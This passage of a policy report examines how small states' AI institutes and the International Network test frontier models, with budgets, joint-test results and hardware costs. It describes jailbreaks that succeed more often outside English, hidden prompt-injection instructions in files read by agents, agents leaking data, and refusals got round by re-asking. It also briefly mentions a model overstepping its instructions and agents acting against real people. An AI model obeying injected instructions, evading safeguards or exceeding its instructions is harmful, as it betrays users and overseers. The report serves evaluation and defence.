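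GovTech Review says the memorandum mirrors Anthropic's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. If so, the wording is a poor guide to what a government will get. AISI has tested Anthropic's models before release under a vague memorandum, while Japan's memorandum mainly covers information and tools. What a government gets seems to depend more on what its testers can offer in return than on the text.

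Anthropic also promised four Australian research institutions A$3 million in credit to use its models for work such as genomics and children's medicine. The same sum would pay to run more than 250 models through AISI's 78 hacking tasks at $10 a run. Free tokens for testing would therefore be a small request for Australia to make in its next negotiation. Early access would be more useful to Australia but is harder to get.

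### Singapore: a university base and a narrower job

Singapore's institute is a partnership between the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. IMDA sets policy and deals with other governments, and the centre works with it on the technical side. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* says the centre has a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, starting in October 2022. The Edge Singapore reported that the money was for five years, an average of S$10 million a year.

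This grant is probably the source of Weatherall's figure of A$11 million a year for Singapore, since the two amounts are close. But it funds the whole centre and began before governments started founding AI safety institutes. It also pays for research on other digital trust technologies, help for companies developing products and the training of 100 researchers, so the amount that goes to AI safety could be much smaller. On the other hand, the grant may not cover the salaries of IMDA's own staff. If the five years run from October 2022, Singapore will need to renew or replace the grant by October 2027.

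The institute mainly tests how models perform across languages and cultures, and how agents behave. It worked with Japan to translate local safety tests into other languages, and with Canada to examine whether AI models that mark other models' answers do so consistently across languages. It worked with South Korea to test whether agents leak data while doing routine office work. It also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI or hand over too much of their thinking to it, and it runs workshops and testing contests for its neighbours in Asia.

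This choice suits the country, because a test written in English can miss failures that affect people who speak Malay or Tamil. It is also useful to larger institutes. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language, anyone with translation software can get round the safeguard. If an AI marker gives higher marks to equally good answers in one language than in another, a tester may report a marking error as a difference between models.

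Singapore gave up an independent view of the gravest risks, since neither of its testing areas covers hacking ability or knowledge of weapons. It names other governments' institutes as partners in its testing work, but no AI developers. It can do most of this testing with models that anyone can buy or download, so it needs less special access. A university can also hire researchers without going through the civil service, and they can publish freely. But the centre would probably need stricter security before a developer sent it an unreleased model.

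| | Japan | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money announced | ¥380 million for fiscal 2024, then ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025, both supplementary budgets | A$29.4 million over four years | S$50 million over five years for the whole Digital Trust Centre |
| Rough yearly value | £1.9 million, then £44 million | £3.8 million | Up to £6 million from the grant |
| Staff | About 30, including part-time staff (March 2026) | Unclear; the budget would cover about 15 specialists at American cost | Unclear |
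| Host | IPA, a public technology agency | Federal government | IMDA and Nanyang Technological University |
| Main work so far | Guides, standards and test tools | Research on groups of agents and on alignment | Tests across languages and of agents |
| Access | Memorandum with Anthropic; promise of Mythos to the government and companies | Memorandum with Anthropic | No developer agreement among its stated partnerships |

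### How much a small team can judge

Thirty people are enough for some serious testing if most of them are engineers and scientists who work on tests. The US centre was testing frontier models in 2024 with about that many staff, though it had about four times J-AISI's money, agreements with the developers and a narrower job. Chaney, by contrast, comes close to saying that an institute of Australia's size cannot contribute to frontier testing at all, and Japan's experience seems to support that view.

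Computing is not the main obstacle either. Running AISI's 78 hacking tasks on 15 models a year would cost 2% to 14% of the Australian institute's yearly budget. Fifteen specialists together work about 25,000 hours a year. AISI needed thousands of hours to build its early test suites, so a team of that size could build and run one good set of hacking tests if it did little else.

The same team could not cover every risk. A laboratory trial like Active Site's would use more than a third of the Australian institute's annual budget to answer only one question about biology. More money would not help the team assess nuclear weapons risks. A small institute that promises to assess frontier risks in general will end up relying on public question sets that models already pass.

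Japan's plan is the best argument for specialising. Japan's Cabinet Office describes three national strategies. It says Britain and the United States build the ability to test inside government, the EU writes rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source software and researchers to produce practical guidance. Japan wants to combine the best of all three. That is a lot for an institute with 30 people, and comments from officials and experts consulted on the plan included a request to set priorities that fit its resources and timetable.

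Specialising has a serious drawback, though. If a new model became much better at hacking, Singapore's language tests would not reveal it, and the government would have to learn about it from a developer or an ally. Developers also have little reason to share an unreleased model with a team whose tests work just as well after launch. Specialising has brought Singapore partners among other institutes, but there is no sign yet that it has brought access to models before release.

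Some specialisms help a government cope with that dependence better than others. Someone who has studied how AI markers make mistakes, or read hundreds of transcripts of agents at work, can read another country's report and ask whether the token budget was too small or the scores were inflated. Writing a handbook for chief AI officers does not teach this. Singapore's work on methods therefore prepares it better to judge frontier risks than most of what J-AISI had produced by March 2026 prepares Japan, even though neither institute was testing for those risks directly.

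Australia still has time to choose a specialism. Hacking would be a good one, because the tests need little secret information, the computing is affordable and the results would help Australia protect its own networks. Developers would also have a reason to offer early access, since new tests might find flaws that the British and American ones miss. But the institute would have to leave most work on scams, deepfakes and chatbots to regulators, even though Australians are already experiencing those harms.

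## The Network's joint tests: what members share and what they do not

Small institutes can also learn by testing alongside larger ones. They do this mainly through the Network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 and guidance for other testers in 2026. They have shared methods, translations and the work of marking answers, but there is little sign that the Network gives them access to unreleased models.

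### Members, money and a new name

Each member takes part through an AI institute or another office that its government has chosen. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and helping more countries take part. It mentions no fee, no minimum number of staff and no requirement that members be able to run tests.

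Technical capacity probably did not decide who joined. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Germany and Italy were potential members after signing the Network's founding document in May 2024. In September, the US government announced that Kenya would be the last founding member instead.

The Network does not appear to have its own budget, so members presumably pay for their own staff and computing. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million at its launch, but for research on the risks of AI-generated content. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists pledges including $3.8 million from USAID, $3 million from the Knight Foundation and $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea. The total seems to count only the first year of South Korea's money.

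The United States was the Network's first chair. In December 2025, around the time of a meeting in San Diego, the Network took its present name and Britain became its coordinator. A draft document cited in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. AISI and the US centre had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

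Members gave different reasons for the new focus. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that better testing builds trust. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* said the American aims were to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that the US centre would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. These aims are easy to reconcile while members are discussing statistics, but they could conflict if a joint test found a serious fault in an American company's newest model.

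The new name describes the work better than the old one, because the joint tests had always been more about methods than whether a particular model was safe. The 2024 mission statement also said that members might share results from their own national tests "as appropriate", but the British and American announcements of the new focus do not repeat this.

### The three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
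|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models, at least three of them open-weight |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general academic questions | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, for the academic questions | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
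| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |

In the November 2024 pilot, members knowingly used tests that had become too easy to separate the best models, to find out whether three institutes testing the same model would get the same score. At first, Singapore's result on the mathematics questions was 89.9%, more than six points below the American one. The teams met weekly, compared their code and transcripts, and found differences in how their software read the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. After the teams corrected these differences, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported 96.2% for Singapore, 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain.

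The reading test produced a larger gap, though no team had made a mistake. The American team scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3 on a measure that combines the share of the correct answers the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. A government comparing scores from two countries could easily mistake this nine-point gap for a difference between two models.

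For the February 2025 exercise, members translated over 6,000 prompts to check whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests. An AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language then judged them too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. On average, the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the paper does not identify which model got which score.

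Models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. On privacy, however, they did worse in English than in some other languages. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

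The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the amount of detail seemed to encourage the test.

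Local reviewers also caught faults in the questions. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes changed their minds when they looked at an answer again. Human marking is therefore an imperfect standard, though a better one than the AI judge.

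The July 2025 exercise moved on to testing agents. In the part that Singapore led, two models could use simulated tools such as email and banking software. In some tests, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the request was unclear or risky, such as posting a set of messages that included a password. The testers dropped Malay and Cantonese from the list of languages and added Hindi.

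*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. These rates reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour, so they are less alarming than they look next to the February results. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use its tools, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each result comes from a single run.

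AI judges were worse at grading agents than they had been at grading conversations. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but one was too strict on 25 English tasks with hidden instructions to leak data. It gave an agent a pass rate of 28%, while Japan's reviewers gave it 84%. A country that relied on that judge alone would have wrongly concluded that the agent failed most of these tasks.

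Britain led the hacking part, which used two open-weight models and two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. (Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, but AISI's *International joint testing exercise* identifies it as Model F.) Uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts per task. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

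Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI warned that this result might not hold for more capable models, and by March 2026 an AISI study had shown clear gains up to 50 million tokens. A member that kept the 2025 budget would underestimate what new models can do. AISI called the July exercise the Network's largest so far, and the Network does not seem to have published a fourth exercise.

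### What Kenya contributes and gains

In the November 2024 pilot, the US institute tested a model in languages including Swahili, using worked examples in English. The model did much worse in Swahili than in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. Three months later, Kenya was itself reviewing answers in Swahili.

For the July exercise, Kenya translated tasks, marked agents' behaviour and helped analyse the hacking tests. It also wrote ten fraud tasks, covering subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools they needed. The other tasks on fraud and data leaks came from public benchmarks, so Kenya, one of the members with the least testing capacity, wrote the only tasks made specially for that part of the exercise.

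A small team could manage this work. The two models gave 1,398 answers per language to a full set of the February prompts. At two minutes each, marking them would take one reviewer about 47 hours. The July exercise produced 312 agent runs per language, which would take 52 hours to mark at ten minutes each. Translation, especially of the tools' code, would add to both totals. The work requires reviewers who know the language and the local context well, but no supercomputer or security clearance.

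In return, Kenya got evidence about a language that people use in its banks, schools and clinics. In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 51% of the July tasks and the smaller one 20%. The smaller model complied, at least in part, with all 29 openly malicious requests to leak sensitive information, and it gave its final answer in Kiswahili only 74% of the time. Even the larger model agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. A Kenyan hospital choosing an AI assistant could use findings like these, but it would need to know which models were tested.

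The Kiswahili results also show why members need to check each other's marking. Kenya's reviewers passed the larger model on all 13 fraud tasks that contained a hidden instruction. On what appear to be the same 13 tasks, Japan's reviewers passed each model at most 31% of the time in English and 23% in Japanese. Differences in translation or marking probably explain at least part of the gap. If the larger model had passed those tasks at the English rate, its overall Kiswahili score would have been about 45%, close to its average across all languages.

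Members also learn by taking part. Singapore gave each team a marking guide and software to calculate its results, and the teams discussed how to handle unclear cases. Between February and July 2025, Kenya's team went from reviewing answers to writing tasks and studying transcripts of hacking attempts, which are skills a government needs to judge other people's tests. The exercise reports do not describe a formal training course for Kenya. After the two AI judges disagreed with its reviewers on about 40% of the July tasks, Kenya also recommended using more reviewers fluent in Swahili and tuning AI judges for the language.

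### What members keep to themselves

The Network has not reported testing an unreleased model. The models in the November and February exercises were open-weight, as were both models in the July hacking tests and the smaller model in the tests of fraud and data leaks. The larger model in those tests was closed and unnamed, so it is less certain that it had been released. The report cites the developer's description of the model's language abilities, which suggests that it was already on the market.

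The exercise reports, the mission statement and the 2026 guidance also do not record members exchanging the full results of tests done before a model's release. The mission statement does not require them to. Members may exchange such results in confidence, and the public would probably not hear about it if they did. But a country considering joining should not assume it would receive them.

Members have tested newer models together outside the Network. The United States and Britain have done so under a bilateral agreement, including a test of an unreleased Claude model in the same month as the Llama pilot. CSIS also lists British partnerships with Canada and France, and American talks with the EU's AI Office about developing tests together. None of these partnerships requires the partners to include the Network's other members.

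The same divide appeared in 2026, when AISI had access to Mythos months before the EU did. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, even though Britain was the Network's coordinator.

Members have good reasons not to share everything. A full report may contain a developer's trade secrets or a working way to bypass its safeguards. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, so a company that lets AISI test a model voluntarily may not want the results to reach the Office. Private tasks are also more likely to end up in a model's training data as more people see them. Members could restrict these details and still send each other a short summary of the results.

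Members have not agreed on what testers should share, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists this as an unresolved question. That July, Canada's institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but withhold jailbreak techniques and the test data on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. This would be a sensible rule for the Network and would let smaller members learn much more than they do now.

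### The guidance of 2026

The February document sets out eight points members agree on. Testers should know why they are running a test, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain the result is. They should also check for faults even when money is short, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

In July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a fuller guide for testers inside and outside its member countries. Any government can use it without joining the Network. For example, a health ministry that wants to test a chatbot could start with an existing public test, after checking that the best models do not already get nearly everything right. It could then run a few questions and compare its scores with published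 ones. A large difference might mean that the supplier is providing a weakened version of the model. The ministry should also have people mark a sample of the answers that an AI judge has marked, and record the model version, supplier and settings so that another team can repeat the test.

The guide is less useful for testing the most serious risks. It covers tests that software or another AI model can mark, mainly sets of questions. It leaves out safeguard testing and human trials, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. It also does not explain how to write a new test or interpret the results. A government could follow every step and still not know whether a model can break into a power company's network. Members plan to agree on further guidance, especially on agents.

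France's institute has also advised on what to do first when time and money are short. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it recommends that testers begin with the decision the test will inform and ask what result would change it. They should then run a small test, and go further only if they find a reason for concern. This advice is especially useful for a small state, which might otherwise spend its whole budget measuring a risk it cannot reduce.

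The guidance also gives influence to those who write it. The fuller guide builds on a draft by NIST, which said that the agreement reached in San Diego reflected much of the US centre's own work. Yet neither of the 2025 exercise reports lists the United States as a participant or explains why. The only visible US contribution to the July exercise was the US institute's version of one of the hacking benchmarks. A week after the Network's launch, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) noted concerns about the US institute's future.

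### Does the Network spread capacity?

CSIS argued before the launch that members could save time and money by dividing up research. It also expected common definitions to help trade, because a company would not have to prove a product safe by a different measure in each market. The joint tests support the first argument, at least for languages. Singapore could not easily have found expert reviewers for Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili on its own, and Kenya did not have to build the software that ran the tests.

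Australia took part in both 2025 exercises before its government had announced an AI safety institute. It drew on experts from the national science agency, a university and small research and security organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In July it was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The EU's AI Office was another, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), so its staff had some practice with agents a year before the Office could demand access to a model.

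Joint tests can teach staff useful skills, but they do not fund more staff. Japan's institute took part in both 2025 exercises and ran the Japanese part of the February one separately. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office still judged that the institute had not been able to run evaluations itself.

The public record largely supports the opposing view that the Network standardises methods without widening access to models. Members outside Britain and the United States have learned to test models that anyone can download or buy. When a much more dangerous model appears, they still depend on its developer or on a government that has already tested it. The Network has also not said how members would warn each other if one found something alarming before a release.

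Even so, skills are useful without access. If a developer offered Kenya an unreleased model, Kenya would get more from it than it could have in 2024. The Network could also use those skills to gain a little more access. The February exercise found that protection against jailbreaks was weakest outside English, and developers would benefit from knowing about such gaps before a launch. When AISI or the US centre next tests a model's safeguards before release, it could ask the developer to let a few reviewers from Kenya, Japan or South Korea try them in their own languages. The reviewers would not need the model's weights or any classified information.

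## Testing without an agreement: open-weight models and free tools

Most of the models in the Network's joint tests were open-weight, and a government can test such models without joining any group. It can download the weights, run the model on its own machines and remove the safeguards, which is deeper access than British or American testers normally get to a closed model. The developer cannot take back the downloaded copy, and the government doesn't have to delay its tests if an ally asks. The drawback is that the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones.

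### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI published its first measurement of this delay in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they came out, and looked for the closed models that performed most like them.

The first part of the study used 70 short hacking tasks. Of these, 18 were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally take an expert. Each model got five attempts per task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and a cap of 50 million tokens, since the low cap could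 have distorted the results, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

The second part used The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

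AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of either open model, so both may be slightly better than they appeared in testing.

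Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. It got further through The Last Ones than GLM-5.2, but was much weaker than the best closed models at the most dangerous kind of attack. The British and American testers tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

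In the latest measurement, from 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences, and that the gap has "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the delay was about five months. On one range with live antivirus software and patched machines, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to say which is better. Neither model finished the hardest range.

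This result matters more than the July one. In July, AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring, but by December an open model had done so.

Measurements of general ability vary more:

| Measurement | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
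| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking; Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index; Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 17 public and private tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

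Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, each use an index that combines many tests. Raschka counts back to the first publicly available closed model with the same score, and notes that companies may have reached that score earlier in private. *How far behind are open models* also found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, whereas AISI found that it had narrowed. Both findings can be right, because the analysis that found a growing gap came out before GLM-5.2 and covers mathematics, reasoning and programming more than hacking. AISI's figures are the better guide for a state worried about cyber-attacks.

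### What a delayed view is worth

When a government tests an open-weight model, it learns about a danger that is already present, because criminals can download the same files on the same day. Such tests are therefore poor early warning but good evidence for decisions about defence. In a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A government could run the same test on the software its hospitals use to learn how quickly they need to install updates.

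Having the weights also lets testers measure what a model could do after further training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights, and that the company says it reduced the model's hacking skills. An attacker might restore some of those skills with further training. AISI found in October that filtering the training data of open-weight biology models worked, but that the protection might not survive further training. A government can measure how much hacking skill returns by training the model further and testing it again, without asking Moonshot.

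A government can also run an open-weight model on a classified network and ask it questions that are too secret to send to a company's computers.

Without an agreement, a government cannot test unreleased models, or ones like Mythos 5 that a company gives only to chosen partners. If a closed model is suddenly much more capable than earlier ones, the government may wait half a year before it can examine anything similar, and longer if developers stop publishing weights. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, so the delay may differ for biological weapons.

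Tests of open models also do not show how well closed ones are protected. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but a person who downloads a model can avoid these controls. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again. To find out how easily its citizens can misuse a closed chatbot, a government has to test that chatbot, which it can do with an ordinary paid account if the company sells access in that country. Nor can it learn from an open model whether a particular closed one tends to overstep its instructions, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's July incident.

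### Renting or buying the hardware

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, with room left for the text it is processing. GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion parameters, which take up about 743 gigabytes at one byte each. vLLM is free software for running models, and its *GLM-5.2* instructions use, by default, one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The same server can hold DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its developer compressed many of them to half a byte each, so the model takes up about 865 gigabytes.

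In November 2026 Spheron charged $38.40 an hour for such a server. Two weeks of testing around the clock would therefore cost:

14 days × 24 hours × $38.40 = about $12,900

GMI Cloud's *Where to run GLM 5 inference in the cloud* lists a price of $2.60 an hour per chip, which would lower the rent for two weeks to about $7,000. Both prices come from the sellers themselves. A state that tested six models a year for two weeks each would spend between $42,000 and $77,000 on rent.

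The price of owning the hardware is harder to establish, but Isambard-AI gives a rough idea. AI Tech Connect's *AISI on Isambard-AI* puts the British government's funding for the machine at £225 million, and University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* says it has 5,448 chips. That is about £41,000 per chip, or £330,000 (about $440,000) for eight. The chips are a different Nvidia model from the H200. The total also includes supercomputer parts that a small buyer could do without, but a small buyer would get a smaller discount. At that price, a state would have to use its server day and night for 16 to 29 months before buying became cheaper than renting, even before paying for electricity and maintenance. Most small institutes should rent, unless they need to keep the machine on a secure site.

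The newest open models need more hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.2. It would need two servers if the weights were stored at half a byte per parameter, and at least three at a full byte. Running it for two weeks would therefore cost between $14,000 and $39,000.

A state can also test open models without any AI chips by paying a company that hosts them. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Opus models. Ten attempts at a range as long as The Last Ones would cost $460 with GLM-5.2 or $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Renting a server for GLM-5.2 would save money only if the state needed more than 150 to 280 100-million-token runs in the two weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2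 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In AISI's December tests, it cost about $42 per successful run (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

With a hosted model, though, the host sees the test questions, and the customer usually can't retrain the model or look inside it. Some hosts also run a slightly faulty version that scores worse than the original, and this is hard to detect. A government could sensibly use a host for public questions and rent a server for private questions and retraining.

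### What the free tools do

AISI gives away much of the software it uses for testing. The main tool is Inspect, which it released in 2024 and which works with both open and closed models. To run a test in Inspect, a tester goes through roughly these steps:

1. Write a list of tasks, each with the correct answer or some other way to recognise success.
2. Choose how the model should attempt them: in one reply, in a conversation, or as an agent.
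3. Start the run. Inspect sends each task to the model and runs any code the agent writes inside a sandbox.
4. Let Inspect score the attempts, by comparing answers, checking for a captured flag or asking a second model to mark the work.
5. Read the log, which records the messages, actions and scores, and compare it with logs from other models.

A tester who doesn't want to write tasks can start with Inspect Evals, which has more than 200 ready-made tests of programming, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. Inspect Cyber provides a standard way to set up hacking tests. AISI built it because testers were spending their time on set-up code instead of designing the networks that agents attack. Inspect Scout helps testers search transcripts. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an agent can break out of a common kind of sandbox, which is useful for a newcomer to know before running anything dangerous.

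These tools save a lot of work. Apollo Research, one of the private evaluators that helped AISI in 2023, dropped its own software for Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR also runs its evaluations on Inspect, but had to build its own cloud platform on top of it.

AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, covers what Inspect leaves out and divides the work into five layers. "Evaluate" is Inspect, and "Isolate" covers how to contain a model according to the risk of the test. "Connect" is a gateway that records every call researchers make to companies' models and controls spending. "Run" provides researchers with machines, data and computing, and "Scale" explains how to host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. The playbook links to the code that AISI has released, but a new institute would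 still have to build some parts itself. AISI published the playbook five weeks before its agents acted against real people, so anyone copying the isolation layer should also study the security changes that AISI announced in October.

Japan's tool, by contrast, is meant to help companies check AI products against J-AISI's guide, which has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. J-AISI released it as open-source software in September 2025. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) says that companies such as NEC, Fujitsu and NTT, which discussed and tried the tool, wanted more ready-made questions for particular industries, faster runs, and the ability to compare several AI judges. They also wanted it to cover agents and attacks that unfold over a long conversation. A ministry could use the tool to check a chatbot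 before offering it to the public, but would learn little from it about whether a model can break into a network.

None of this software replaces skilled staff. They have to get a trillion-parameter model running, and Isambard's *Distributed inference* guide explains that the largest models must be split across several chips and often several machines. Small countries can find people who do this. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* shows users of a Bulgarian supercomputer how to host an earlier Moonshot model, but it assumes they can already write scripts for a shared machine. A team that can only run Inspect won't know whether to believe the scores, so an institute also needs people who can write new tasks, improve a model's performance and spot a faulty run in a transcript. It also needs a security engineer to contain the agents.

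### Do leaked questions make free tests worthless?

Most free tests are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the text developers use to train new models. A model may then get a question right because it has seen the answer. J-AISI's task force lists preventing this among the problems it has yet to solve.

*How far behind are open models*, which covers nine public tests and eight private ones, provides some of the best evidence on how much it matters whether test questions are public. For each test, the researchers chose a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each score. The delay was 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Public questions therefore seem to make open models look several months more advanced than they are, probably because their developers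 train on the questions or on very similar ones.

Leaks may not explain the whole difference. Testers often run open models on outside hosts to keep private questions from the developer, and a faulty host would lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to part of one of the private tests, which could have raised the scores of closed models. Both effects would make the gap between open and closed models on private tests look too large. Public and private tests show the same trend over time, so public scores are still useful even if they are inflated.

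Leaks also cast more doubt on a pass than on a failure. A model that fails questions whose answers it may have seen very probably lacks the ability. If it passes, the tester needs to check with fresh questions, which a state can get cheaply. It can rewrite public questions so that the old answers no longer work, or write its own in a language that few developers pay attention to. It can also build hacking tasks from flaws made public only after the model's release, which the model cannot have memorised.

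The tester can then compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. If there are 100 of each and the model gets about half right, the scores must differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a small private set will reveal only serious score inflation. The private set will stay useful for longer if the state runs it only on open-weight models on its own server, because then no developer or host sees the questions.

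## When one state can rely on another's tests

Any government can test an open-weight model, but the most capable models are closed, and few states will get access to them before release. Most governments will have to rely on another state's tests to judge those models. There are also too few testers for every country to do the work itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes have a few hundred full-time staff in total evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Giving each of the United Nations' 193 members a team of 30 would take nearly 5,800 people.

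A state can reasonably base a decision on another state's test if five things are true:

1. The tester is competent.
2. It tested the version of the model that people in the relying state use.
3. It reports its findings fully and in time.
4. Its interests do not distort the report.
5. The findings hold for the relying state's languages and infrastructure.

Small doubts about each of these five add up. If a government is 90% sure of each one, and its doubts are unrelated, it should be only 59% sure of all five together.

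A reassuring result depends on all five, but a warning depends on fewer. If AISI shows that a model took over a simulated network, the model can do that, even if AISI's report is incomplete. If the model fails in AISI's tests, it might still succeed with a larger token budget or different tools. A state can therefore act on a foreign warning much more safely than on a foreign all-clear.

### Competence and the right version

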